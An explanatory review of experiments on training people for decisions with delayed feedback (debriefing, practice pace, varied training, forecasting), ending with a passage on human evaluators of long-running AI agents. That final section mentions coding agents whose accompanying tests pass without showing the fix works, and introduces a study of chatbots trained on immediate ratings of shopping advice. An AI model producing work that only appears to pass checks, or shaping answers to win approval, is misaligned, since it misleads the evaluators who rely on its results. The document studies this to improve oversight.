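Some researchers in system dynamics draw a different lesson from people's failure to learn. They argue that people make decisions mainly by intuition and seldom analyse a problem unless prompted, so a short course in analysing systems will have little effect on what they do. In their view, trainers should instead give people a very large number of decisions to make, so that their intuition improves.

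These researchers tested the idea by randomly assigning 25 professionals to either analytic training or intensive practice in making decisions. They reported that the results could not disconfirm their theory, which is weak support for it. If the groups were about equal, each had 12 or 13 people, and an experiment that small is likely to detect a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation. The average effect of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi found was less than half that size, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of either kind of training.

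The best evidence for repetition comes from the beer game, where students in a study by Martin and colleagues made more than 450 decisions before their costs levelled off. Students in the deer herd experiment made only 100 decisions, and people in the water plant experiment made about 44 in each round. Many experiments may stop before repetition has had time to work.

Gonzalez's theory that people store and reuse past decisions can explain both findings. Fast practice gives people more experiences to store, but those who struggle to keep up may store them badly. People who find the task easy can benefit from fast repetition, which fits the finding that high scorers at the water plant did well at either pace.

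The experiment with professionals compared practice with analysis and did not test pace, so it doesn't contradict the water-plant study. A trainer could follow both recommendations by giving people many decisions at a speed they can manage, although that would take more time than either experiment allowed.

### Slow practice has not faced a long delay

The experiments that found a benefit from slow practice used a task whose main difficulty was time pressure. In the water plant, a counter on the screen showed how much water remained after each deadline, so people saw their results within minutes even when the clock ran at a third of the speed. Slow practice may therefore not help a purchasing manager whose orders take months to arrive and who already has plenty of time to think about each one.

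Extra time may not help, because Sterman's players lost track of their orders in the simulated economy even without a time limit. In such tasks, people may need to know what to think about more than they need more time. The shopkeeper can use a spare minute to add up the goods on the way, but only if they know those goods matter.

Compressing the delay could teach a skill that depends on remembering recent decisions, and that skill might fail when the real delay returns. In a simulator, a shopkeeper who receives a delivery after half a minute can remember the order and the reason for it, but a real shopkeeper may have forgotten both after three weeks. Keeping a written record of them might help, though these experiments tested neither the problem nor this remedy.

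The water-plant experiments held total practice time equal, so the fast group had more rounds. They can't show what would happen if both groups had the same number of rounds, for example because the slow group practised for longer. Participants took the test the day after practice, on the scenario they already knew, so the results don't show whether the advantage would last for months or whether more varied practice would help with new scenarios.

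An experiment with the flooded shop could separate the effects of the two changes. The simulator would pause for each order, so the researchers could control the thinking time and the wait for deliveries independently. Some players would have ten seconds to place each order and others a minute. Within each group, some would see the shop's next week immediately and others would wait until the next day. Everyone would place the same number of orders, and would later run a shop with different demand and a delivery time of several real weeks. This final test would show whether people can still use what they learned when they have to wait for the results.

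## Does a debriefing turn experience into knowledge?

Extra time is of little use to people who don't know what to think about. A trainer can show them what to consider in a *debriefing*, a structured review of a finished task. By then, people no longer have to watch the system while making decisions, and the results of their early decisions have arrived.

*Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks Through Structured Debriefing-based Interactive Learning Environments* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of debriefing. In an *outcome-oriented* debriefing, people compare their own solution with an expert's. In a *process-oriented* debriefing, a debriefer explains how the system works and how this produced the results.

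### Going back over the flood

The shopkeeper who ignored the goods on the way could go through a process-oriented debriefing in four steps.

The shopkeeper starts by recalling the orders for the first six periods, which were 30, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 0. For each order, the debriefer asks what the shopkeeper saw and expected. The shopkeeper ordered 30 the second time on the guess that the first order had been too small. Notes made at the time would help the shopkeeper remember this.

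Next, they trace each result back to the decisions that caused it. The stock peaked at 130 in period 6. An order takes three periods to arrive, so the deliveries in periods 3 to 6 came from the orders in periods 0 to 3. Those orders added up to 110 units. The shop sold 40 over those four periods, and the other 70 took the stock from 60 to 130. The first two orders were enough to close the gap of 40, and the next two produced the whole surplus. The stock kept rising after the shopkeeper ordered nothing in period 5 because the 20 units ordered in period 3 had not yet arrived.

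The debriefer can then draw the feedback loop. A low stock leads to large orders, which fill the shelf three periods later, and the full shelf stops the ordering.

The third step is to discuss what was uncertain. In period 1, the shopkeeper couldn't know whether customers would keep buying 10 units, or whether the flood had also hit the supplier. A few spare units might have been sensible protection against those risks, but that doesn't explain 30. Without this discussion, people may blame bad luck for the results of a bad rule, or abandon a good rule after bad luck, like the doctor who changes the rule after every surprising patient.

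Finally, the shopkeeper states a rule for next time and tests it against the record. A rule that counts all the stock on the way, like the one followed by the shopkeeper who never overshot, gives an order of 20 in period 1 instead of 30.

An outcome-oriented debriefing of the same flood would show the shopkeeper that an expert ordered 30, 20 and 15 units, and that the expert's stock rose smoothly to 100. Copying those orders works if the next flood also ruins 40 units. But if it ruins 20, the expert would order 20, 15 and 12.5. A shopkeeper who copied the old orders would buy 35 units above normal sales to fill a gap of 20. Qudrat-Ullah suggests that outcome-oriented debriefing may be enough for well-structured tasks that people have learned well, while tasks with uncertainties need process-oriented debriefing.

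Many organisations already hold reviews that cover some of these steps. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), asks medical teams to recount the key events accurately, analyse why they happened, reinforce what went well, and discuss how to change the plan for future cases. A shopkeeper could follow this guidance and still learn the wrong lesson, because asking why the stock rose in period 6 doesn't lead anyone back to an order placed in period 3 unless the debriefer knows about the delay.

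### Managing a fishery

Hassan Qudrat-Ullah tested debriefing with a simulated fishery. In each of the game's 30 years, players decide how many ships to order and how much of the fleet to use. Ships catch more when fish are plentiful, so early profits encourage players to buy more ships. The larger fleet depletes the fish, the catch per ship falls, and players may have to take recently bought ships out of service. People find it hard to judge the level of a stock, such as the fleet or the fish population, from what flows in and out.

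A program compares each player with a benchmark rule. It adds up the yearly differences between the player's result and the benchmark's, so a player who does exactly as well as the rule scores 0.

His first experiment, presented in 2005, compared people who had a debriefing with people who used the same simulator without one. He measured their performance, what they knew about how the variables were related, the rules of thumb they developed, and the mental effort they spent on decisions. Debriefing helped on all four measures.

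Researchers who later pooled studies of debriefing calculated a performance gain of 2.83 standard deviations for the version he published in 2007, and their totals imply that the experiment had 78 participants. That gain is about seven times the average effect of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi found, and it means the average player with a debriefing would beat more than 99% of the players without one. One innocent explanation is that the players without a debriefing all did about equally badly, which would make any difference look large when measured in standard deviations. The researchers who pooled the studies looked for something in the method or subject that would explain this result and two other extreme ones, and found nothing.

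The later experiment compared outcome-oriented and process-oriented debriefing with no debriefing. The players were executive MBA students at three Canadian universities (99 in total, inferred from the reported statistics). Everyone played a training round and a scored round. One group then had a short break without discussion, while the other two each had one kind of debriefing, a scripted discussion with a debriefer. All three groups then played a second scored round. Afterwards they answered 14 questions about how pairs of variables were related and two open questions about their strategy. Two independent experts marked the open answers.

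Players who had either kind of debriefing performed better than those who had none. Players who had the process-oriented kind performed best and also scored highest on both knowledge tests. Players without a debriefing showed no reliable improvement in knowledge, even though they had managed the fishery three times.

Qudrat-Ullah reports that the differences between the groups were very unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they were. His performance score is an average over the rounds people played. If it includes both scored rounds, one from before the debriefing and one from after, it would understate the benefit of the debriefing. None of the groups did reliably better than the benchmark rule, and he writes that nobody should expect people to become experts after a couple of rounds.

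According to the paper's abstract, the two debriefed groups did not differ in decision time, but the results section reports that the process-oriented group was faster. According to the conference abstract of *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks*, however, the outcome-oriented debriefing made people more efficient, so we can't tell whether understanding the system slows people down or speeds them up. The check that the groups began with equally good rules of thumb also contains an error, because an F-ratio of 0.876 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.42, not the printed 0.878. Either value would mean that the groups did not differ reliably at the start.

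The debriefer did not help during the second scored round, so the gain outlasted the help, but only by one round of the same game.

### Adding a debriefing to other help

A debriefing can also come after other kinds of help. *Yes we can* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2014) compared three groups. One received a facilitator's help before the task, another before and during it, and a third before, during and after it. In *System Dynamics Based Learning Environments*, Qudrat-Ullah explains what a tutor can do at each stage. Before the task, the tutor can describe how the system works. During it, the tutor can make goals explicit, help people keep track of them and give diagnostic information. Afterwards, the tutor can help people reflect on their experience.

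The group with all three kinds of help did best, followed by the group with help before and during the task. To his surprise, the group that received help only before the task did poorly. This agrees with the disappointing results of diagrams, tips and long instructions, and suggests that people need to act before an explanation helps them much.

The experiment can't show that the debriefing caused the best group's lead, because that group also got the most help overall and the most attention. A fourth group given only a debriefing would have separated the effect of the debriefing from the effect of the extra help and attention.

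The study measured performance, the two kinds of knowledge, and transfer to a different task. Its abstract gives a single ranking of the groups without the sizes of the differences, so the ranking is weak evidence about how much of the lead carried over to the different task.

All of these experiments come from one researcher, and both comparisons of debriefing with no debriefing used a simulated fishery. There is also less evidence than the number of publications suggests. YFile, York University's news site, describes a book by Qudrat-Ullah about an experiment with fishing-fleet managers and the same five measures as his 2016 paper, so the book probably reports the same experiment. The only earlier experiment on debriefing in dynamic tasks that he named in the 2016 paper was his own. A result this large needs confirmation from another laboratory, preferably with a task that Qudrat-Ullah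 did not design.

### Forty-six samples, mostly with quick results

Debriefing has much broader support outside dynamic decision tasks. Armies, airlines and hospitals have used it for decades, often under the name "after-action review". In 2013, two psychologists pooled 46 independent samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. On average, debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. Without the three most extreme samples, one of which was Qudrat-Ullah's, the average improvement was 0.54. The average debriefing lasted about 18 minutes, and longer ones were not reliably more effective.

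The psychologists describe this as an improvement of 20% to 25%. Those percentages match the number of places a person would gain in a ranking of 100 people, not the rise in their score. An effect of 0.67 means that the average debriefed person did better than about 75% of the comparison group, instead of the 50% we would expect if debriefing made no difference.

| Kind of debriefing | Samples | Effect, all samples | Effect without the three extremes |
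|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| With video or other aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Team review, team's results measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
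| Team review, members' results measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The psychologists conclude that a facilitator probably helps, though only two samples lacked one. Structure may also help, but nearly all the debriefings had at least a moderate amount. Measuring a team's results after a team review showed a large advantage, but removing two extreme samples shrinks it from 0.79 to 0.14. Video and similar aids made little difference. The way studies measured performance had the clearest effect. Studies in which somebody rated the performance found an average gain of 1.07, compared with 0.58 in studies with objective measures, perhaps because raters expected the debriefed people to do better.

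Many of the studies in this meta-analysis did not assign people to groups at random. Australian Catholic University appraised it, along with a later meta-analysis of 61 studies, for people who teach health professionals. The university concluded that debriefing improves performance in healthcare, but rated the overall quality of the first meta-analysis as modest because its studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

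The 2013 meta-analysis provides very little evidence about late results. The psychologists did not record how long people waited to see the effects of their actions. Judging by the titles of the 31 studies, most are about resuscitation, surgery, medical emergencies or team exercises, where an action usually has visible effects within seconds or minutes. Only the title of Qudrat-Ullah's fishery experiment clearly refers to a system with slow feedback. The average of 0.67 is therefore mostly evidence about people who saw their results promptly and then discussed them.

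A debriefing could help more when results are late, because people then have more trouble connecting causes and effects by themselves. But it could also help less, because people may no longer remember what they did. A resuscitation team can review its work right away, while a review of a purchasing decision may have to wait for months and then rely on records of what people ordered, knew and expected. In a simulated task, the computer records the decisions and shortens the wait, which may be one reason the fishery players did so well.

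### Three questions on a handout

A debriefer costs money, so researchers have tried getting people to question themselves. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, Donovan, Güss and Naslund (2015) describe an experiment that Güss and other researchers reported in *Conscious versus Unconscious Processing in Dynamic Decision Making Tasks*, using a simulated forest fire. During a break, some players answered questions about what they understood well, what they didn't understand, and what they would do differently when they returned to the game. They did better than both players who had no questions and players who worked on something unrelated in the break, so the rest alone can't explain the gain.

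Donovan and colleagues gave 38 graduate business students a ten-minute talk on the steps of a decision, from defining a goal to evaluating the result. The students also received a handout that asked what they had done well, what they could do better, and how they could use the steps more effectively. They kept the handout while they ran a simulated chocolate company for at least eight simulated months. Another 31 students ran the company without the talk or the questions. The analysis left out two students from each group because of computer problems.

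Each student started with about $2.2 million, and both groups lost money on average. The trained students' balance averaged $1.66 million over the eight months, compared with $1.22 million for the others. The difference was 0.97 standard deviations, which is large for ten minutes of training.

The trained students also changed their decisions on advertising, sales staff and market research more often, about 16 times in total compared with 11 in the other group. They hired fewer sales representatives, produced less chocolate and came closer to meeting the unfilled demand for nut chocolate that the program had built into the first two months. However, those who had lost a lot of money by the second month did not change their decisions reliably more often in the third, although the training had asked them to evaluate their results.

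Reflection probably did not cause these results. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire, given after the game, about how much they tended to reflect. Students who scored higher tended to lose less money, but they made slightly fewer changes, while the trained students made many more. Donovan and colleagues write that the training helped the least reflective students most, but their statistical test found no reliable difference between the gains of more and less reflective students. Nobody recorded whether the students answered the questions on the handout, so the talk about the steps may have caused the results instead.

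The groups were also two sections of the same evening course, and the researchers did not assign students to them at random. The sections had the same professor and were similar in age and computer experience, but some other difference between the classes could have contributed to the difference in results. The students played only once, with the handout beside them, so the study measured how they performed while they had help.

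These three questions also have a weakness when results are late. A shopkeeper who asks "What can I do better?" in period 2, with 60 units still on the shelf, may well answer "Order more". A question that names the delay, such as "Which of my decisions haven't taken effect yet?", would direct attention to the effects still to come, but neither experiment tested one.

### A list of sixteen errors

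Another quick method is to warn people about mistakes before they make them. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training in Complex, Dynamic, and Uncertain Situations* (Hermida and Güss, 2024), an experimenter gave students a list of 16 common errors and spent about ten minutes going through it with them. The errors included failing to consider how a situation develops over time and not monitoring one's own decisions when things are going well. Error management training usually encourages people to make mistakes and explore them, but this version only described the errors, so it was closer to feedforward than to a debriefing.

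The first experiment used the same chocolate company, but this time the researchers assigned students to groups at random. After 12 simulated months, the 40 trained students averaged $1.27 million and the 36 others averaged $0.96 million. The difference of 0.40 standard deviations was less than half of what Donovan and colleagues found, and it was not statistically reliable by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The comparison leaves out five students with extreme losses, three of them trained.

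Trained students reported fewer errors than the others, about 5 compared with 6. But they had seen the list before playing, and may have wanted to seem to have followed it. The computer's record of their decisions is better evidence, and it showed no reliable difference between the groups in how much they changed their decisions from month to month, how long they took over the first two months, or whether they spent too little or too much. Students who changed their decisions more often earned more, but the training did not reliably make students change them more often.

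In the second experiment, 99 students directed fire engines and helicopters against a simulated forest fire for ten minutes. The trained students again did better, but they did not report fewer errors. The researchers had excluded 12 students whose records were incomplete, perhaps because they had left the simulation early. Eight of these came from the smaller, untrained group, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. The fires also spread quickly enough for players to see the effects of many decisions within the ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have to wait for results.

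## Which gains last, and which carry over to new tasks?

Most experiments on these remedies ended within hours or days and tested people on the task they had just practised. This is a weak test of training meant to help someone in a job. Pan and Bjork (2020) think of retention in terms of weeks, months or years. By that standard, players who do well an hour after a diagram is taken away have shown very little retention.

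### Good practice scores can hide poor learning

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well people do during or just after training, from *learning*, the lasting change that training produces. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments. In many of them, practice scores alone would have misled a trainer about how much people had learned.

In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three arm movements, each of which meant knocking over three small barriers in a set order. Some practised one movement 18 times before starting the next, while others practised all three in random order. The people who repeated one movement at a time were faster during practice, but ten days later the random-order group was faster and also did better on a new movement. Random order probably helped because people had to recall the movement each time,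 as they would on the test, instead of repeating what they had done a few seconds earlier.

Help can have the same effect. In a 1968 experiment, people learned to follow a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided people did better during training and shortly afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided people did better, and the guided people had retained no more than people who had only watched. A card that tells beer-game players how much to order also prevents errors during practice, so these results are a reason to suspect that the players' skill will fade when the card is taken away.

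Practice can be useful even after scores stop rising. In 1929 Krueger had people study lists of words until they could recall every word, then had some of them study the lists as many times again. The extra study had no visible effect at the time, but those people remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Similarly, the students who played 20 beer games had costs that levelled off after about nine, but the remaining games may still have made their skill last longer.

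In a task closer to managing a system, varied practice worsened performance at first but improved learning. Van Merriënboer and colleagues had people find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on very different problems made more errors than those whose problems were alike, but later solved more new problems.

Learners are poor judges of which gains will last or carry over to new tasks. In a 2011 survey, 93% of students thought studying in one long block taught them more than spreading the study out, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. People who have just tried a decision aid or a training schedule may be no better at judging whether it taught them anything.

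Soderstrom and Bjork draw mainly on studies of movements and word lists, where people can see at once whether they were right. At the water plant, people who practised at full speed or with extra tasks had a harder time and learned less, so difficulty in itself doesn't help. Perhaps difficulties help when they make people recall or compare what they will need later, and harm when they use up the attention needed to do so. That would explain both sets of results, but the water-plant experiments did not test it.

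### What would have to carry over?

Keeping a skill is easier than using it in a new task. Gibson (2007) wrote in *Learning and transfer in dynamic decision environments* that transfer "has proven elusive" in tasks such as bargaining, firefighting and process control. People in these tasks decide repeatedly under time pressure, and a result may relate to any of several earlier decisions, so it is hard to know which one worked and should be repeated elsewhere.

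*Learning in Dynamic Decision Tasks* (1997) describes an earlier computer model that assumes people learn both how their actions affect results and which actions produce the result they want. The difference matters when the task changes. In the flooded shop, one shopkeeper may have learned that goods arrive three periods after an order, and another only that 20 is a good order when the shelf holds 60. If the target rises from 100 to 200, the first can work out new orders, but the second's rule no longer applies. If the supplier becomes slower, both have something to relearn.

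Gibson's 2007 model adds a step before the decision. In the model, people learn to sort what they see into categories that call for similar decisions. A shopkeeper might learn the category "short, but enough is coming" and wait whenever it occurs. The same person could then recognise it on a hospital ward where several beds are empty but enough patients have booked admissions. Someone who had only learned which order to place at particular stock levels could not apply that knowledge on the ward.

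Gibson compared this two-stage model with a one-stage model that learns no categories, using people's decisions in an online bargaining task. Both models correctly predicted aspects of how people learned. The two-stage model more closely matched people's decisions when they moved on to a new but related bargaining task, and it also accounted for important features of how the better performers learned. The evidence is indirect, because the model, like Sterman's ordering rule, may not describe how people think. But if Gibson is right, training should help people notice which situations are alike, and repeating only one situation would be a poor way to do that.

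### Searching for objects nobody has seen before

Gonzalez's theory that people reuse decisions from similar past situations leads to the same advice. People who remember a wider range of situations are more likely to recall one that resembles a new problem. DDMLab, her laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, calls this the Diversity Hypothesis.

Gonzalez and Madhavan, in *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, tested whether varied training helps people detect new objects. Their 36 students searched X-ray images of luggage for dangerous objects. On the first day, students in two groups of 12 each searched 400 bags. Before every hundred bags they memorised five objects, and half the bags contained one of them. They had four seconds per bag and then learned whether they had been right. One group's five objects were always of a single type, such as knives. The other group looked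 for a knife, a gun, a pair of scissors, a glass object and a metal tool.

A third group had no training. On the second day, all three groups searched 100 bags for dangerous objects that belonged to none of the five types. Nobody told them what to look for or whether they were right.

| Training | Objects found, day 1 | Objects found, day 2 | False alarms, day 2 | Seconds to find an object, day 2 |
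|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five types of object | 72% | 69% | 11% | 1.92 |
| One type of object | 85% | 35% | 28% | 2.71 |
| None | – | 30% | 20% | 2.18 |

Students who trained on one type of object did better all through the first day. On the second day they did no better than students who had not trained, while the group with varied training found twice as many objects. Some of the statistics reported for the second day imply as many as 60 participants instead of 36, so the exact significance levels are doubtful, but the gap is very large.

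A second experiment, with 72 people, varied both the number of types people trained on and the number of examples of each type (Brunstein and Gonzalez, 2010, *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training*). People were best prepared for new objects when they had trained on several types with only a few examples of each. The researchers had expected more examples to help as well as more types.

Brunstein and Gonzalez describe earlier research showing that the benefit of varied practice has limits. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people who often searched for common tools became better at finding rare tools, but searching for one category did not help with an unrelated one. Other researchers found that performance dropped sharply whenever new targets replaced familiar ones, though it stayed above its starting level. Varied practice seems to prepare people for things related to what they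 have already seen.

For the shopkeeper, this suggests practising with different delivery times, demand patterns and kinds of stock. But the students in the luggage study did not manage a system, and they got their results within seconds during training. In Langley's experiment, players of the oil industry game faced changing scenarios, but those who got extra help still lost their early lead. No group played an unchanging scenario, so the experiment can't show what effect the variety had.

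### Half a term of stocks and flows

A longer course might teach a principle that people can apply widely. Sterman (2010), in *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, tested this with MIT students in an introductory half-term course. Two of its 80-minute sessions were entirely on stocks and flows, and the students also did the reading and one assignment on the subject.

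On the first day the students saw a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over 30 minutes. Nearly all could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 51% could say when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. Of these students, 86% had already played the beer game, most of them about a year earlier, but having played it made no difference to how well they did.

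In the ninth session, Sterman gave 167 students new graphs of people entering and leaving, and asked them to draw how the number inside would change. He changed the problem so that they could not succeed by remembering the original one. After the course, 25% of answers were wrong, compared with 46% for the previous year's class, who had done the same task on their first day. On the hardest graphs, where the flow of people followed a curve, 41% were wrong, compared with 64%. Only 13% of students simply copied the shape of a flow, compared with about 33% of the previous year's class.

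Students in the two years had similar backgrounds, but Sterman did not assign them to take or skip the course. He also tested them only about a week after their assignment on stocks and flows was due, in the room where they had learned the material. He left open how long the skill would last and whether students would use it outside class, where nothing signals that a problem is about accumulation. Drawing a graph correctly is also easier than placing good orders. In an earlier experiment by Jensen that Sterman reviews, 15 system dynamics students had to balance simulated populations of rabbits and foxes, and they succeeded about as often as engineering students and first-year students. The groups were small and differed in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training doesn't help people control a system.

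Other studies of teaching accumulation have had mixed results. Pala and Vennix found that students in a system dynamics course improved more on the department store problem than students in a research methods course, but students were not randomly assigned to the groups, and everyone saw the same problem twice. In their two other experiments, students did worse on one problem after the course and no better on another. Phuah (2010) found a significant improvement after conventional teaching but not after a new teaching method.

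### An hour of training and months of waiting

The best test with real delays comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies ran tournaments in which university teams forecast political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project won by training forecasters, having them work in teams and markets, grouping the best of them together, and combining their forecasts with algorithms (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Because it used all these methods together, its win doesn't show that the training worked. But the project also randomly assigned individual forecasters to receive training or not, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the trained and untrained forecasters over four tournaments.

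The forecasters were volunteers with an average age of about 41, and two-thirds reported some graduate education. Each year they could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They gave a probability and could change it until the question closed.

The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases. A forecaster asked whether foreign powers will impose a no-fly zone in a civil war would look up how often this had happened in comparable wars. If it had happened in 2 of 40, the forecaster would start at 5% and adjust for how this war differed. The training also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, updating a forecast on new evidence and avoiding common biases. In the first year, a separate group learned to explore scenarios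 and question assumptions instead. Later versions added graphics, short quizzes and a section on politics.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the gap is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each forecast over the days it stood, and compared people question by question because the forecasters had chosen different questions.

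| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score | Gap in standard deviations (calculated from the printed averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, reasoning | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2011–12, scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.3 |

The gain from training was reliable every year. The printed averages for the last tournament show the untrained forecasters ahead, but the two figures seem to have been swapped, since the text and the statistical test both support an advantage for training. Trained forecasters did not spend reliably more time on their forecasts, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is little evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions,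 and calls this training a rare exception.

The effect lasted for a whole tournament, about nine months, with trained forecasters more accurate at both the start and the end. But the project repeated the training each year, so nobody can tell whether a single hour would still have helped two years later. In the last tournament, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used, and this would have reminded them of the training. The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer, so it covers only people who kept going.

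In that last year, forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were most clearly linked to better accuracy. Forecasts that people explained with lessons from a post-mortem, a review of an earlier forecast, were less accurate than others. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because people usually hold a post-mortem after a bad forecast. The political section was not linked to any improvement.

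Comparison classes are especially useful when results arrive late, because a forecaster can apply them on the first day, before learning whether the forecast was right. A year of waiting for results seems to have taught people less, since forecasters who had already competed in a tournament were not reliably more accurate than newcomers.

The forecasts, unlike the shopkeeper's orders, had no effect on what happened next. The tournaments show that a short explanation can improve judgments for months, but not that it helps people manage a system that reacts to their decisions.

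### Five remedies compared

In the table below, "supported" means that at least one experiment found a gain, and "contradicted" means that the experiment found no lasting advantage. "Mixed" means that the findings conflict or that the experiment could not separate the remedy's effect from that of other help. Explaining beforehand includes tips, courses, forecasting training and replays of an expert.

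| Remedy | Helps while present | Lasts after removal | Lasts over days | Carries over to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining beforehand | Mixed: faster learning (Langley and Morecroft), no reliable gain in profit (Gary and Wood) | Mixed: yes for an expert's replay (Gonzalez), no reliable gain from a diagram (Gary and Wood) | Supported: one day (Gonzalez), months in forecasting (Chang and colleagues) | Mixed: yes on a new graph problem (Sterman), no for a glass box (Pronovost and colleagues) |
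| Feedback about the task | Supported: Balzer and colleagues, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid | Contradicted: Langley | Untested: Langley's players chose their own gaps between rounds | Untested: Langley changed the scenario but not the system |
| Decision aids | Mixed: small gain from a rule card (Bois), harm from a timeline (Hodgetts and colleagues) | Contradicted: Langley | Untested: Bois left the card with the players | Untested: Bois used one game |
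| Slower practice | Mixed: no gain on the first day, faster improvement later (Lerch and colleagues) | Supported: Lerch and colleagues | Supported: one day (Lerch and colleagues) | Untested: Lerch and colleagues repeated the same events |
| Debriefing | Supported: questions kept at hand (Donovan and colleagues) | Supported: one further round (Qudrat-Ullah) | Untested: Qudrat-Ullah tested the next round | Mixed: combined with other help (Qudrat-Ullah) |

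Some cells depend on unusual evidence. A debriefing takes place after a task, so "while present" fits it badly. That cell uses Donovan's students, who had questions beside them as they ran the chocolate company and had not been randomly assigned to groups. For slower practice, the test without help and the test a day later were the same test. The forecasting questions changed every year but were still forecasting questions, so the training's success counts as lasting but not as carrying over to new tasks.

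### Why the table is weaker than it looks

Many of the experiments had only 10 to 20 people in a group, too few to measure a modest gain reliably. Suppose a remedy really improves scores by 0.4 standard deviations, about the average gain from feedback. With 16 people in each of two groups, the measured gain is statistically reliable only if it exceeds about 0.7, which happens in roughly one experiment in five. In that experiment, the measured gain would be almost twice the real one or larger. The other four would seem to show that the remedy does nothing. A "supported" cell may therefore exaggerate the gain, and a "contradicted" cell may hide a modest one.

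Also, most participants were students. People who already have firm beliefs about their job, like the managers who ran the simulated service company, may be more resistant to a remedy that works for students.

Studies that ran only a single session, such as Gary and Wood's, are an even greater problem for the middle columns. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it. After two days and after a week, the students who had tried to recall it remembered more. If the same happens in dynamic tasks, a remedy that looks useless at the end of a session could work better a week later than the one that looked best.

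When people repeat one task, it is hard to tell what they learned. Players of the beer game and the water plant could have improved just by remembering when things happened. Changing the scenario would have been a small addition to these experiments, and it would have filled several of the empty cells in the table's last column.

Few researchers have repeated each other's work. All the experiments on debriefing people after a fishery task come from Qudrat-Ullah, and the studies of expert replays, slow practice and luggage screening come from Gonzalez and her colleagues. When Hsiao and Richardson reviewed the field in the late 1990s, they called most findings on aids and displays still controversial. Forecasting training has the strongest evidence, with a reliable gain in four tournaments and hundreds of forecasters, but all of it comes from one project.

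## What could a causal model give people who judge long-running AI agents?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people dealt with the results of their own decisions. A growing number of people now judge decisions made by AI systems. A *long-running AI agent* is an AI system that works through many steps over hours or days with little human input. An *evaluator* is a person who judges such an agent's work in order to accept it, correct it or provide ratings that developers use to train later versions.

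In late 2026, an evaluator can give an agent a task in the evening and find a finished program or report in the morning. The record of how the agent produced it may be too long to read. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection for testing programs that diagnose failures, average 156 steps. An evaluator with other work to do will mostly judge the finished product, whose faults may not appear for weeks, if ever.

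### Is an evaluator like the shopkeeper?

Evaluators share the shopkeeper's main difficulty. Suppose an evaluator approves ten pieces of work a week and a fault takes four weeks to appear. By then the evaluator has approved about 40 more pieces, and any of them could be the source.

Early signs can mislead an evaluator too, just as the half-empty shelf made the shopkeeper's first order look too small. An agent's work looks sound when all its tests pass, even if the tests can't detect a fault in the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents that fixed slow programs, found that in most cases the tests that came with a fix also passed on the old, slow code.

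But the shopkeeper chose each order and can remember, at least for a while, what it was for, whereas an evaluator has to work out from a record why the agent did what it did. Unlike the shopkeeper, though, the evaluator can have a computer store every step, and can often run the agent again from an earlier point.

The shopkeeper's deliveries also always arrive eventually, but an evaluator may never see the result if nobody notices the fault or somebody else repairs it. More experience can't teach evaluators about results they never see.

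Finally, the agents keep changing. Anthropic, an AI company, released three new models for coding agents between September 2025 and February 2026. An evaluator who has learned how one agent tends to behave may find that the next one fails differently, so evaluators need skills that carry over to new tasks. Few of the laboratory experiments tested whether skills carried over.

### Work that looks good when it arrives

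The clearest evidence that approval can fail to match results comes from a study of shopping advice. Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with *hindsight simulation*, in which raters see a simulated consequence before they rate. In a simulated shop, a chatbot had a list of product features, and customers knew only what it told them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings of the conversation alone and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. During training, another AI model played the customers and raters.

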